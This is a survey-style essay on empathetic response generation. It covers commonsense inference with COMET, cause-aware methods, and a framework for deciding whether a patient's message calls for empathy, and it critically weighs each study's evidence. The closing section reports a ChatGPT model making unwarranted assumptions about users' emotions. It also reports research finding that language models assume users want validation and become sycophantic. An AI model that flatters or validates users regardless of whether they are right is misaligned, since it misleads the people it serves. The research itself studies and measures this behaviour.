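People leave out whatever they expect the other person to fill in. The writer of message A doesn't explain that they wanted a licence, that they had practised, or that they will have to pay for another attempt. A friend would assume all of this and might answer, "After all those lessons, too." In *CEM*, Sabour, Zheng and Huang (2021) argued that a dialogue system needs to make similar assumptions, because users shouldn't be expected to explain their whole situation and how they feel about it, and people use commonsense to infer what is implied. In one of their examples, a user felt pretty good after setting a personal record on the overhead press. A listener can infer that the user is proud and has worked hard, although the message mentions neither.

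This argument is stronger in one respect than the argument for finding causes. An inference about what the user wants adds new information, whereas a cause span only directs the system to words it already has. The inference often supplies what the span leaves out, such as that the speaker in the house-party example wanted to go. Sabour and colleagues count such intentions, desires and needs among the main objects of cognitive empathy.

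The drawback is that the added information is a guess based on what people in such a situation usually want or feel, and this user may be different.

### ATOMIC, COMET and the five relations

Most of these systems get their guesses from ATOMIC, the collection of if-then inferences that He and colleagues also used to build their dialogues. Each entry is a triplet (e, r, i), where e is an event, r is a relation type, and i is an inference about the person involved, called PersonX. Empathetic dialogue systems generally use five relations. The inferences for message A in this table are invented.

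| Relation | What it describes | Possible inferences for message A |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | What the person was trying to do before the event | to get a driving licence |
| xNeed | What the person had to do or have first | to take lessons, to book a test |
| xReact | How the person feels afterwards | ashamed, disappointed |
| xWant | What the person wants afterwards | to practise more, to try again |
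| xEffect | What happens to the person as a result | has to pay for another test |

ATOMIC also has a relation for the person's character, xAttr, which might yield "careless" for message A. Sabour and colleagues left it out because inferring someone's character from a single event means judging them, which they don't consider part of empathy.

A fixed collection can't cover everything people bring up in conversation. COMET is a language model trained on ATOMIC's triplets to write the inference i when given an event e and a relation r, so it can produce inferences for events that ATOMIC doesn't contain. The first version used OpenAI's original GPT model. The systems described here mostly use a later version, built on BART and trained on the 2020 edition of ATOMIC.

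The five relations are not equally useful for message A. The user has already said they are ashamed, so xReact adds little. The inferences about lessons and the licence are safe and would let a reply acknowledge the effort behind the attempt. The xWant inferences are riskier, because someone who has just failed again may want to book another test that evening or give up learning to drive.

### How CEM combines feelings and circumstances

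CEM was an early system built on COMET. Its predecessor, KEMP, had used ConceptNet, a general knowledge graph, mainly to recognize implied emotions. CEM takes the last utterance, adds a tag for each relation, and uses COMET to generate five inferences per relation. Sabour and colleagues treat the xReact inferences, which are mostly single emotion words, as affective knowledge, and the inferences from the other four relations as cognitive knowledge about the user's situation.

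An encoder turns the inferences for each relation r into a vector, h_r. CEM attaches this vector to every word of the conversation:

U_r[i] = H[i] ⊕ h_r

Here H[i] is the vector for the i-th word, and ⊕ joins two vectors end to end. Sabour and colleagues attach the inferences to each word instead of adding them once after the conversation, which lets the inferences affect how the system represents that word. In a message about being "ready for a puppy", for example, the system attaches the inference "to get a dog" to the word "ready".

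Further encoders process the joined vectors, one for the affective relation and one for the cognitive relations, which gives five versions of the conversation. CEM predicts the emotion label from the xReact version. To write the reply it joins all five into one representation, H_all, and mixes them:

H_mix = MLP(σ(H_all) ⊙ H_all)

The function σ converts each number into a weight between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies each number by its weight, so 2 becomes 1.76 and −2 becomes −0.24. The MLP, a small neural network, then learns how to combine the weighted numbers. Sabour and colleagues mix the relations because affective knowledge alone would tend to produce replies like "You must be proud", while cognitive knowledge alone would tend to produce replies like "You must have worked really hard".

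Models trained on EmpatheticDialogues kept producing phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that", so CEM also has an additional training loss that weights each word by 1 − f/f_max, where f is the word's frequency and f_max is the frequency of the most common word. The most common word therefore has a weight of zero, and rare words have weights close to 1.

CEM predicted the right emotion label 39.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the best earlier system tested. Accuracy fell to 33.8% without the affective inferences and to 36.4% without the cognitive ones. This is fairly good evidence that COMET's inferences contain information about the user's feelings that a small model would otherwise miss.

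The evidence about replies is less clear. CEM's share of distinct two-word sequences was 2.99%, against 2.10% for MoEL, but it fell to 1.96% when Sabour and colleagues removed the diversity loss and kept all the inferences. When crowdworkers compared replies for empathy, they preferred CEM to MoEL by 52% to 38%, and CEM to MIME by 50.3% to 41.6%. No one rated a version of CEM without the inferences or one without the diversity loss, so some of its lead could come from using fewer stock phrases.

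In the puppy conversation, the user had decided some months earlier they were ready for a puppy and had "put the word out". MIME and another earlier system, EmpDG, both told the user how proud they must be, and MoEL said it was glad the user had not got a dog. COMET's inferences included "to get a dog", and CEM replied, "That is great! Did you get a good dog?" CEM's reply is a clear improvement, although the user had not said they had found a dog. The human listener asked what "put the word out" meant.

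### Adding the responder's side

CEM's inferences are all about the user. Fu and colleagues objected that a person who responds to someone's news has intentions and feelings too, and that these do not always follow from what the other person wants. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the training conversations whose situation descriptions are closest in meaning to the new one, to serve as examples.
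2. For each example, have COMET infer what the user wanted and felt (xWant and xReact). From the human listener's actual reply, have it infer what the listener intended and felt (xIntent and xReact).
3. Have COMET infer the new user's wants and reactions.
4. Give all of this to ChatGPT, which writes the responder's intention, the responder's reaction, and then a reply of no more than 30 words.

COMET can't infer the responder's side for the new conversation because there is no reply yet, so ChatGPT has to infer it from the examples.

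One test user was scared of bugs and had found one in their hair. COMET inferred that the user wanted to get rid of bugs, go to the doctor or run away. With these inferences, ChatGPT listed the responder's intentions as comforting, helping and offering advice, then suggested bug spray or a hat. Without them, its reply was a question about whether the user had managed to get the bug out. Fu and colleagues present the longer reply as better because it gives detailed suggestions, but many people would probably prefer the question.

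The test of the method used GPT-3.5, with two examples per prompt, on 250 single-message conversations. The emotion a classifier detected in the reply matched the label 28% of the time, compared with 6% for ChatGPT given the same examples but no inferences. EPITOME's exploration score rose from 0.34 to 0.77 and its emotional reaction score from 0.92 to 1.12, while interpretation rose only from 0.07 to 0.10. Crowdworkers preferred the new replies for empathy by 50.7% to 36.0% but were almost evenly split on coherence, at 42.7% to 42.0%.

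The prompts may have differed in more than the inferences. The full prompt casts ChatGPT as a friend of the user who is "empathetic sometimes", whereas Fu and colleagues describe the plain version's prompt as containing only the examples and the new message. Some of the gain could come from the role instruction.

Longer conversations benefited less. With several turns of context and two examples, the emotion match rose from 8% to 20% and exploration from 0.32 to 0.40, while interpretation fell slightly. Fu and colleagues attribute this to COMET, which was trained on single events and is less effective at drawing inferences from long exchanges. That is a serious limitation for dialogue, where the last message often makes little sense without the earlier ones.

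The scores of the human listeners' own replies put these gains in perspective.

| Replies | Emotion match | Interpretations | Explorations | Emotional reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 19% | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT with inferences | 24% | 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.11 |
| T5 with inferences | 13% | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

ChatGPT expressed about twice as much emotion as the human listeners but almost no interpretation, which is the measure closest to cognitive empathy. This result is awkward because the inferences are supposed to improve understanding. Fu and colleagues point out that strong interpretations often involve sharing a similar experience, and that ChatGPT tends to respond as a machine.

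T5, a much smaller model trained on EmpatheticDialogues, gained more in interpretation. Its score was 0.11 without inferences, 0.17 with inferences about the user, and 0.27 with inferences about both people. Even so, human judges preferred it to CEM for empathy by only 42% to 40%, and they found CEM more informative.

### Inferences that contradict the conversation

Fu and colleagues also checked COMET's output by hand on 60 samples from EmpatheticDialogues. The inferred intentions were acceptable in 51 samples and the inferred reactions in 46. The rest missed the context or contradicted themselves. For example, when a speaker called something unfortunate and "very sad really", COMET gave both "to be sad" and "to be happy" as intentions.

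A bad inference can make a reply worse than no inference would. One user was grateful for their family after an incident with a friend. COMET inferred that the user wanted to make amends with the friend, and ChatGPT offered to help with "making amends", although the user had not suggested that they were at fault. Without the inference, ChatGPT asked what had happened.

Many of these errors arise because CEM and similar systems give COMET only the last utterance. *Cause-Aware Empathetic Response Generation via Chain-of-Thought Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman whose husband took the bathroom apart for repairs and still hadn't finished six months later. In her last message, she says he had promised to finish within a month and that she has now called a contractor. From this, COMET inferred that the person needs to have a job and "gets yelled at by wife". The second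 inference might be true of the husband, but the system would treat it as information about her.

COMET seems to have mixed up the people in another conversation too. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qi, 2026) reproduces COMET's inferences for a speaker who suspects that their friends are only interested in their money. The speaker's last message is about the friends, who never pay and always look to the speaker when the bill comes. COMET's inferred intentions included "to avoid paying bills", which fits the friends, and its inferred reactions were annoyed, angry, happy, sad and satisfied. From the speaker's first-person description of the situation, COMET inferred anger, sadness and frustration, and no positive emotions.

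### Filtering the inferences

One remedy is to let COMET produce its inferences as before and then discard the bad ones. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Empathetic Dialogue Generation by Dynamically Infusing Commonsense Knowledge*, used the user's emotion as the test of relevance. Their system, DCKS, has an emotion classifier, g, that it applies both to the conversation, z_ctx, and to each relation's inferences, z. It removes the relation whose inferences agree least with the conversation about the emotion:

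z_removed = argmax_z L(g(z), g(z_ctx))

L is the classifier's loss, which is large when the two predictions differ. DCKS repeats this until one relation remains. It also uses the removals to compute a correction, which it applies while writing the reply.

One user had ended up staying at home for the holidays. DCKS predicted "lonely" and removed every relation except xIntent, whose inferences included "to be home" and "to relax". It replied that it was sorry to hear that and asked what the user had done at home. CEM asked, "Did you enjoy it?" The DCKS reply suits a lonely user better, but "to relax" hardly suggests loneliness, so it's unclear whether the remaining inferences led to the better reply.

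Human raters gave DCKS 4.13 out of 5 for empathy and CEM 3.49. DCKS identified the emotion correctly 49.2% of the time and CEM 36.8%, but DCKS was built on the pretrained model BART, while CEM was trained from scratch. When Cai and colleagues kept COMET's inferences out of the emotion classifier, DCKS still reached 44.9%, so most of its lead in accuracy probably comes from BART. Removing only the selection step lowered accuracy to 46.5% and the two-word BLEU score from 10.6 to 9.5.

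Chen and colleagues object that an inference can match the emotion and still conflict with the facts. In another DCKS example, a user has lent a friend a lot of money and trusts him to repay it. The relation kept was xNeed, with inferences such as "to ask for a loan". But it was the friend who needed to ask for a loan, and an emotion classifier cannot detect that error.

Qi's system, DCC, extends CEM with a softer filter that keeps all five relations but gives each a weight:

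α_r = 5 exp(s_r) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The score s_r comes from comparing the relation's inferences with the whole conversation. If all five scores are equal, every weight is 1. A relation with 4% of the total score gets a weight of 0.2. Removing the filter lowered the share of distinct two-word sequences from 4.9% to 3.7% and raised perplexity from 36.1 to 37.7. Emotion accuracy rose slightly, from 46.1% to 46.9%. However, Qi ran each version only once and warns that small differences may be due to chance.

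Qi's filter strongly suppressed xReact, whereas DCKS tended to keep it. The design of DCKS almost guarantees this preference, because xReact is a list of emotion words and so is the most likely of the five relations to match an emotion label. Still, the two filters were trained on the same dataset and differ on which relation is useful, so neither is a reliable guide to what matters in a conversation.

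DCC predicted emotions with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for CEM, but it also had the speaker's description of the situation, which a real user wouldn't supply. DCC's accuracy fell to 36.6% without the component that combines inferences from this description with inferences from the dialogue. A language-model judge rated DCC's replies more relevant and coherent than CEM's, but not significantly more empathetic. A small human study did favour DCC for empathy.

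Instead of filtering, a system can learn to balance the inferences against other information. Xu Wang, Bo Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC*, a separate project from He and colleagues' dataset of the same name, argued that earlier work had treated emotion causes and commonsense in isolation. A cause tells a system what an inference should be about, and commonsense helps explain why the cause matters. Their framework trains separate encoders for emotion, cause and commonsense, adds the three outputs, and computes from the sum a mean μ and a spread σ. It then samples a single vector that represents the user's situation:

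z = μ + σξ

where ξ is random noise. During training, one loss teaches the encoders to tell apart different values of the same factor, such as happy and sad, and another draws the three factors closer together. When the system writes a reply, it adjusts z in small steps towards points where classifiers detect the desired emotion, cause and commonsense more strongly, and the pretrained model DialoGPT turns the result into words.

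In one test conversation, drunk drivers had almost run the speaker off the road. The framework identified that near miss as part of the cause, COMET added the inference "to be in danger", and the system replied, "do you have any injury?" The human listener had asked nearly the same thing. On empathy, judges preferred the framework to CASE, a 2022 system that combines emotion and commonsense but not causes, by 55.8% to 32.1%. Its lead over the strongest of the three rivals was smaller, at 49.6% to 41.5%.

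Removing the commonsense encoder lowered emotion accuracy from 48.4% to 32.5%, and removing the cause encoder lowered it to 31.0%. But accuracy also fell to 32% or 33% when Xu Wang and colleagues removed either of two parts of the training procedure that contain no knowledge, so these large drops may only mean that the system works badly when any major part is missing. COMET still receives only the last utterance, so the framework has to learn to work despite irrelevant inferences, as CEM did.

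### Inferring with the next reply in view

In *Sibyl* (2023, later revised to use newer models), Wang, Li and colleagues traced the problem to a more basic cause than COMET's short view: many replies can suit the same conversation, and each draws on different background knowledge. The conversation so far is therefore not enough to determine which inferences are relevant, and the system also needs some idea of where the conversation is going.

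Sibyl replaces COMET's five relations with four kinds of inference: what in the conversation will prompt the next reply, what may happen afterwards, what the user feels, and what the listener will try to do. To create training data, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each conversation and the listener's actual reply, and asked for these inferences. They then trained smaller LLaMA models to write the same inferences from the conversation alone, without the reply. Five annotators checked 400 of GPT-4o's inferences and on average found at least 89% of each kind reasonable.

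Wang and colleagues tested Sibyl on Gao and colleagues' example of the lonely mother who was thinking of joining a local group. With COMET's inferences, a LLaMA model generated a question about whether she lived in a big city or a small town. Sibyl's inferences were that the responder would want to encourage her and mention benefits for her and her children. With these, the model generated a reply saying she could make friends for herself and for them, the same point the human listener had made.

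GPT-4o rated the empathy of replies from LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues, on a scale from 1 to 3. The model scored 1.85 without inferences, slightly lower with COMET's (1.75) and higher with Sibyl's (2.40). It scored only 1.12 with inferences from DIALeCT, a model that reads the whole dialogue and had beaten COMET on BLEU. Reading more of the conversation evidently wasn't enough to make the inferences helpful.

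The responder's intention was by far the most useful of Sibyl's four inferences. Removing it lowered two-word BLEU from 9.25 to 7.05, while removing the inference about the user's emotion lowered it only to 9.12. BLEU measures similarity to the human listener's reply, and predicting what that listener was trying to do strongly hints at the wording. Much of Sibyl's benefit may therefore come from planning the reply rather than understanding the user better. This fits the human ratings on ESConv, where Sibyl's clearest advantage over the plain fine-tuned model was in the helpfulness of its suggestions (57.0% to 21.8%). Its advantage in overall support was much smaller (37.4% to 30.1%).

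These gains nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 without fine-tuning it. The judge scored its empathy at 2.171 without inferences and 2.176 with inferences from either COMET or Sibyl.

### Inferring from the cause of the emotion

Chen and colleagues kept COMET and changed what it reads. Their method, CFEG, first finds the cause of the user's emotion and then computes

k_r = COMET(r, c)

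for each of the five relations r, where c is the cause span. In CEM, the last utterance takes the place of c. For message A this would make little difference, because the cause is most of the message. It matters more in longer conversations. For the woman with the unfinished bathroom, the inferences now included completing the repairs promptly and feeling annoyed with her husband.

Like Gao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues used a model trained on RECCON to label causes in EmpatheticDialogues. Their model, the open LLaMA-7b, achieved a macro-F1 (F1 averaged over categories) of 74.2% on RECCON's test set and 72.3% on 100 EmpatheticDialogues conversations that they checked by hand. They consider this good enough for the purpose, but COMET still sometimes starts from the wrong words, and all five of its inferences are then based on that mistake.

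CFEG uses a single prompt containing instructions to analyse the emotion, identify the cause and respond empathetically, followed by five complete example dialogues, the new conversation and COMET's inferences, written as short sentences such as "He needs to have a haircut." Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b to answer in a fixed form. The model first writes "He feels {emotion} because he says {cause}", then states whether the listener is glad or sorry to hear it and whether it will reassure or sympathize, and finally writes the reply. This combines chain-of-thought prompting with fine-tuning, since the model learns to write the intermediate steps and does not just follow an instruction to do so.

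In one example, a user had burned their hair with a hair dryer and was embarrassed to go out. COMET's inferences from the last utterance were that the user needed a hair dryer and wanted to wash their hair. Its inferences from the cause were that they needed a haircut and wanted to fix their hair. CFEG's reply was that the problem was temporary, that their hair would grow back, and that a haircut might help, a suggestion that clearly comes from the inference that they needed one.

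Graduate students and experienced annotators rated replies to 200 conversations from 1 to 5. CFEG scored 4.51 for empathy, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 4.12 and CEM 2.89. When annotators compared replies directly for empathy, they preferred CFEG's 59.0% of the time and ChatGPT's 37.5%. ChatGPT scored higher for fluency, with 4.78 to CFEG's 4.49. CFEG's empathy result is good for a 7-billion-parameter model, though it had the advantage of training on conversations from the same dataset as the test conversations.

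Chen and colleagues also removed parts of CFEG one at a time. The empathy rating fell to 3.65 without fine-tuning, to 3.76 without the reasoning about emotion and cause, and to 4.01 without the statements about the listener. They report 3.92 without COMET's inferences, which would mean the inferences add more than half a point. However, they report the same ratings on all four human-rated scales for the version without the example dialogues. Two different systems are unlikely to match on every scale, so one row may be a copying error, and the figure for the inferences is unreliable.

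The wording of the fixed form had a surprisingly large effect. When the model wrote "Emotion:" and "Cause:" as headings, the empathy score was 4.02, almost half a point lower than with "because". Putting the cause before the emotion gave at most 4.27. Changing the wording affected the score by more than the gap between CFEG and ChatGPT, so it is hard to attribute that gap to better knowledge of the user.

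The most direct test of the relevance problem compared four sources of knowledge. Three evaluators rated how well the inferences matched the user's emotion and how well they fitted the conversation.

| Source of the inferences | Match with the emotion | Fit with the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, from the last utterance | 3.61 | 3.24 |
| COMET, with DCKS's selection by emotion | 4.15 | 3.98 |
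| ChatGPT, asked for the knowledge directly | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| COMET, from the cause span | 4.12 | 4.47 |

Starting from the last utterance was clearly the worst choice. Selecting by emotion scored as well as starting from the cause on emotional match, as expected of a filter designed for that, but half a point lower on fit. Chen and colleagues' objection to DCKS therefore has some support, at least in their own study's ratings.

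Starting from the cause can also make a system miss what the user says later. One speaker described feeling beautiful and confident on her wedding day, then admitted in her last message that the feeling was hard to recapture. CFEG identified the wedding as the cause of her confidence and urged her to treasure those moments forever. The human listener agreed that the day would be hard to repeat and told her she had a lot to be confident about. The reply most needed to address her last message, although in the earlier example the last message had misled COMET about the bathroom.

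ChatGPT gained little from the added knowledge. Its empathy rating rose from 4.12 to 4.15 with COMET's inferences from the last utterance and to 4.27 with inferences from the cause. Asking it to reason about the user's situation in its own words, without COMET, raised the rating to 4.30. Sabour and colleagues chose COMET partly because it contained knowledge that pretrained language models of the time did not readily have. ChatGPT apparently had enough of that knowledge already, so the system may not need a separate model to infer what users leave unsaid.

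## The case for deciding first whether a message calls for empathy

Cause detection and commonsense inference both start after a system has decided to reply with empathy, so neither can be used to identify users who only wanted an answer.

Randhawa and colleagues argue that work in this area, including CEM, CFEG, Sibyl and Gao and colleagues' system, improves how a system empathizes but assumes that empathy is wanted. The assumption did little harm with EmpatheticDialogues, where listeners were told to be empathetic, but it suits a medical question service poorly. Someone who asks "What is the use of Tylenol?" needs a sentence or two about pain and fever, and a sympathetic opening would be strange.

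Randhawa and colleagues propose an earlier step to complement the existing methods. A system would first judge whether a message calls for empathy, and of which kind. If it does, a cause-aware or commonsense method can help write the reply. The proposal differs from the existing methods mainly in what it assumes about incoming messages. Methods for emotional conversation can usually assume that the feeling is stated or easy to infer, while health questions often contain only faint, ambiguous or purely medical signs of it. *Computer says "No"* (2022) had already argued against empathetic conversational AI in general, but Randhawa and colleagues want empathy wherever a patient's message calls for it.

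### The Empathy Applicability Framework

The framework consists of two yes-or-no judgements about a patient's message: whether the doctor's reply should contain an emotional reaction, and whether it should contain an interpretation. Randhawa and colleagues adapted both from EPITOME but apply them before anyone has written a reply. They left out EPITOME's third part, explorations, because they studied single messages that each get one reply, and because a doctor has to decide whether to acknowledge a feeling before asking more about it.

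The two judgements are separate, so a message may call for warmth, understanding, both or neither. If it calls for neither, the patient mainly needs information and the reply should keep to the facts.

Randhawa and colleagues read 300 patient questions and grouped the recurring themes to find the cues for each judgement. These are the cues that a message calls for empathy, with examples taken or shortened from their guidelines.

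| Judgement | Cue in favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Severe negative emotion | "I'm terrified about my recent diagnosis of cancer." |
| Emotional reaction | Inferred negative state | A patient is "a little alarmed" by some bleeding |
| Emotional reaction | Serious symptoms | Months of numb, weak limbs that could be multiple sclerosis |
| Emotional reaction | Concern for a close relation | A mother asks about a lump on her five-year-old |
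| Interpretation | Expression of feeling | "Nothing seems to be helping." |
| Interpretation | Experiences or context affecting the patient's emotional state | Pressure at work, and now trouble sleeping |
| Interpretation | Symptoms with an emotional impact | Migraines that make hobbies impossible to enjoy |
| Interpretation | Distressing uncertainty | "Will chemo be fatal?" |

A message is less likely to call for an emotional reaction if it asks a factual or hypothetical question, concerns routine health management, or describes symptoms neutrally. It is also less likely to call for an interpretation in these cases, as long as it contains no distressing uncertainty or personal context.

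Randhawa and colleagues base their approach on patient-centred communication, an account of what communication between clinicians and patients should achieve, taken from work on cancer care. They use two of its functions, responding to emotions and managing uncertainty. Because this ties the need for empathy to its clinical purpose, a message can call for empathy without using strong emotional language.

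Several of the cues need no emotional wording. In one example from the guidelines, a 78-year-old who has a hernia after bowel cancer surgery asks whether it can be cured. In another, a parent writes that their son has had headaches for a week despite medication. Neither message mentions a feeling, so a classifier based on emotional words would probably miss both. Under the framework, both call for an emotional reaction, the first because of the illness and the second because the patient is the writer's child.

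### Messages A, B and C under the framework

Only message C is a health question, so the framework applies to the other two by analogy. For message A, about the failed driving test, both answers are clearly yes. The user expresses a strong feeling, which supports an emotional reaction, and describes the circumstances behind it, which a reply can interpret. A system could then pass the message to a method such as MvP-ECR or CFEG.

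"I'm upset" also gets two yeses, because the user has stated a feeling. But there is almost nothing to interpret, and the most useful reply would be to ask what happened. That would be exploration, the part of EPITOME that the framework omits.

The right classification for Message C is not obvious, even though the framework was made for cases like it. A liver transplant with worsening blood tests fits the description of serious symptoms, which would justify an emotional reaction. But the guidelines' standard example of routine health management is a patient with diabetes, also a serious chronic condition, who asks how often to check their blood sugar. An annotator could reasonably classify "Should I repeat the test?" as routine too.

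Interpretation is less likely to apply. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, someone asks what raised liver enzymes in their husband's blood test mean, and the correct answer is that no interpretation is needed. By that standard, a good reply to message C might begin, "I'm sorry you're dealing with this after a transplant," and go straight to the test and the transplant team. It would not add, "You must be terrified of losing the new liver," because the user has given no sign of that fear.

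### Testing the framework on real patient questions

Randhawa and colleagues took 9,500 questions in equal numbers from two public collections of online medical consultations, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq. They set aside 1,500 for human annotation, used 200 of those for training and dropped four with missing text, which left 1,296.

The two annotators were a man with a computer science degree and a woman with a linguistics degree, both from Pakistan and highly proficient in English. For each question, they made the two judgements independently and chose the cue that best justified each one. They could briefly look up a condition if they didn't know how serious it was. If they were unsure whether a question mattered emotionally to the patient, they were told to trust their own feeling. GPT-4o labelled each of the same questions five times using the framework's cues and examples, and a majority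 vote decided the final label.

| Judgement | Agreement between the annotators (1,296 questions) | GPT-4o's agreement with them (820 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 76%, kappa 0.52 | 81%, kappa 0.61 |
| Interpretation | 69%, kappa 0.40 | 83%, kappa 0.66 |

The 820 questions are those on which the annotators agreed about both judgements. GPT-4o did worse when the comparison included every question, with a kappa between 0.36 and 0.53 against individual annotators.

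These labels support the claim that many messages don't call for empathy. The published counts imply that annotators said yes to 52% of the questions they agreed on for emotional reactions, and 53% for interpretations. A system that always empathizes would therefore be wrong about nearly half of the questions with an agreed answer. The proportion would differ in other settings, since people who write to a doctor's website ask more factual questions than people who write to a friend.

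Randhawa and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each judgement, based on RoBERTa, which turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector h_i. The classifier gives each vector a score and a weight, and adds the weighted vectors together:

s_i = tanh(w·h_i + b)

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

v = Σ_i a_i h_i

A final layer uses v to decide between yes and no. Because tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, no word can have more than e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. A word such as "cancer" can therefore count for more than its neighbours but can't easily outweigh the rest of a long message.

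| Classifier | Emotional reaction, macro-F1 | Interpretation, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the annotators' labels | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4o's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression on words and short phrases | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Linear support vector machine on words and short phrases | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The main classifiers also beat random guessing, the two fixed answers "always applicable" and "never applicable", and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The comparison with o1 favoured the classifiers, because they had learned these annotators' conventions from examples, while o1 had to guess them from a short definition of each judgement, without the cues.

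### Where the judgements diverged

In most disagreements, the second annotator saw a need for empathy and the first did not. This was true of 238 of the 315 disagreements about emotional reactions and 316 of the 398 about interpretations, calculated from the published counts. The annotators also relied on different cues. The first classed 412 questions as purely factual when judging emotional reactions, and the second only 38. The first cited serious symptoms nine times, and the second 150 times. After three rounds of training and discussion, they still had different thresholds for what counts as a need.

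Randhawa and colleagues identified three sources of disagreement by reading samples of the disputed questions. Only the first author assessed the samples, which were small, so the percentages are rough.

Everyone had trouble judging implied distress. In more than half of 50 disputed questions, a reader could reasonably either infer distress or decide that the patient only wanted facts. For example, when one patient asked about pain and her menstrual cycle, the female annotator saw distressing uncertainty and the male annotator saw a request for a diagnosis.

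The guidelines contribute to this problem. They list "I am wondering if I should see a doctor" as an example of distressing uncertainty, but treat a swollen ankle followed by "Should I be concerned?" as neutral. GPT-4o also received clearer examples than the annotators. The annotators' document gave "Should my wife also get examined?" alone as a sign of distress, while GPT-4o's instructions included "I feel lost" before it. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between the annotators and the model.

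GPT-4o and the human annotators disagreed about clinical severity. GPT-4o cited serious symptoms in 100 questions where the annotators saw no need for an emotional reaction. The first author reviewed 25 of these and judged GPT-4o to be right in about 40% of them, including one about complications after a liver transplant. Another 16% were borderline, such as a prolonged mild fever after kidney stones. In the remaining 44%, GPT-4o had overreacted to vivid but minor symptoms, such as a numb lip after dental treatment.

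GPT-4o also tended to treat physical discomfort as emotional distress. The first author reviewed 45 disputed questions in which GPT-4o had cited either the emotional impact of symptoms or the patient's personal circumstances. In 20–25% of them, it had correctly identified distress that the annotators missed, and in the rest it had mistaken discomfort for distress.

Randhawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's largely Western training data may explain this last pattern, since their South Asian annotators often saw only a minor inconvenience. That is possible, but the study had no Western annotators for comparison. The procedure also exaggerates differences in how often GPT-4o and the annotators used a cue, because GPT-4o could list every cue it found while the annotators mostly chose one. GPT-4o cited an effect on daily life in 30% of questions and each annotator did so in about 3%, but an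 annotator who noticed such an effect may have chosen another cue as the better fit.

### How much the classifier scores show

The classifiers were trained and tested only on questions where the annotators agreed, so the macro-F1 of 0.92 measures performance on the easier questions. The annotators disagreed about at least one of the two judgements in 476 of the 1,296 questions (37%), and implied distress was a major source of disagreement. A working system would have to answer those questions too, and they are where a classifier is most needed.

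The logistic regression results support this too. That model only counts words and phrases of up to three words, yet it reached 0.84 and 0.80, so much of the agreed data must contain wording that indicates the answer. RoBERTa's higher scores show that context helps, but they don't measure how well it handles a message like C, where the need for empathy depends on what a rising creatinine level means after a transplant.

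Randhawa and colleagues could reply that when people don't agree on an answer, there is no correct label for a classifier to predict. They regard much of the disagreement as real ambiguity and recommend models that learn each annotator's judgements separately, so that a system can report how divided people would be. This seems better than forcing a consensus, though they haven't yet tried it.

Randhawa and colleagues deliberately chose annotators without medical training. They argue that the patient is the one who will find a reply empathetic or cold, and earlier studies found that clinicians often overlook patients' emotional cues and rate their own empathy differently from how their patients rate it. But the annotators were reading strangers' questions, and a patient who has lived with a transplant for years probably knows more about its dangers than either of them. *What Users Cannot See*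 (2026) found a related weakness when it compared lay evaluators' judgements of supportive chatbot replies with reference judgements from clinically trained raters. The lay evaluators had particular trouble noticing when a reply endorsed the user's view of a situation. Randhawa and colleagues accept that a larger group with more clinical expertise and more varied backgrounds would be better.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how much empathy a message needs. The parent of a boy with headaches and the patient terrified by a cancer diagnosis both get a yes. Randhawa and colleagues say they deliberately limited the framework to this first decision, and that degrees of need and estimates of uncertainty are a natural extension. The limit matters most for borderline messages, where a wrong yes adds a sentence of sympathy that the patient can skip, but missing a need for empathy may leave a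 frightened person with a bare list of instructions. Macro-F1 doesn't account for this difference in harm.

The larger gap is that the study evaluated only the labels. Randhawa and colleagues wrote sample replies to show how a doctor might use the labels, but they didn't test whether a system that receives them writes better replies, and other researchers don't yet seem to have done so. Randhawa and colleagues also insist that clinicians keep the final say over how and when to express empathy, partly because patients may find automated sympathy hollow and partly because some may become attached to it.

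### Do systems misjudge what users want?

The framework is mainly useful if language models sometimes misjudge whether a message calls for empathy, and OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its models did. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new ChatGPT model, says the previous one could make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". When a user asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, the older model began by telling them they weren't broken. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users complained of feeling "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. OpenAI presents the new model's reply as going straight to the answer, but the reply's first sentence still reassures people that there isn't usually "something wrong with them".

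*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Crowdworkers read personal questions and said what kind of support was involved. For one set of messages, 94% of judgements were that the writer wanted comfort or reassurance when the question was addressed to another person. When the workers imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, 58% expected either. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. Language models learn mostly from conversations between people, and they gave these messages high scores for seeking validation.

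The two groups answered slightly different questions. One group judged what the writer was seeking, while the other said what they would expect from an AI, which may be less comfort than they would like. Even so, the results suggest that an applicability label made for human doctors may need to be changed for a chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues also found evidence that a model's judgement of the user's needs affects its reply. They trained simple probes to find a direction, v, in a model's internal activity that corresponds to an assumption such as "the user wants emotional support". They then shifted the activity, h, along that direction while the model was writing:

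h_steered = h + αv

A positive α strengthens an assumption, and a negative α weakens it. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies more validating, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information made them less validating.

This supports getting the judgement right first, but another of their results was that asking a model to write out its assumptions before replying sometimes made the reply more sycophantic, meaning more likely to affirm the user whether or not the user was right. A preliminary step can make a reply worse if the model first guesses that everyone wants comfort. The framework's explicit cues for "no" might prevent this, which would be worth testing.

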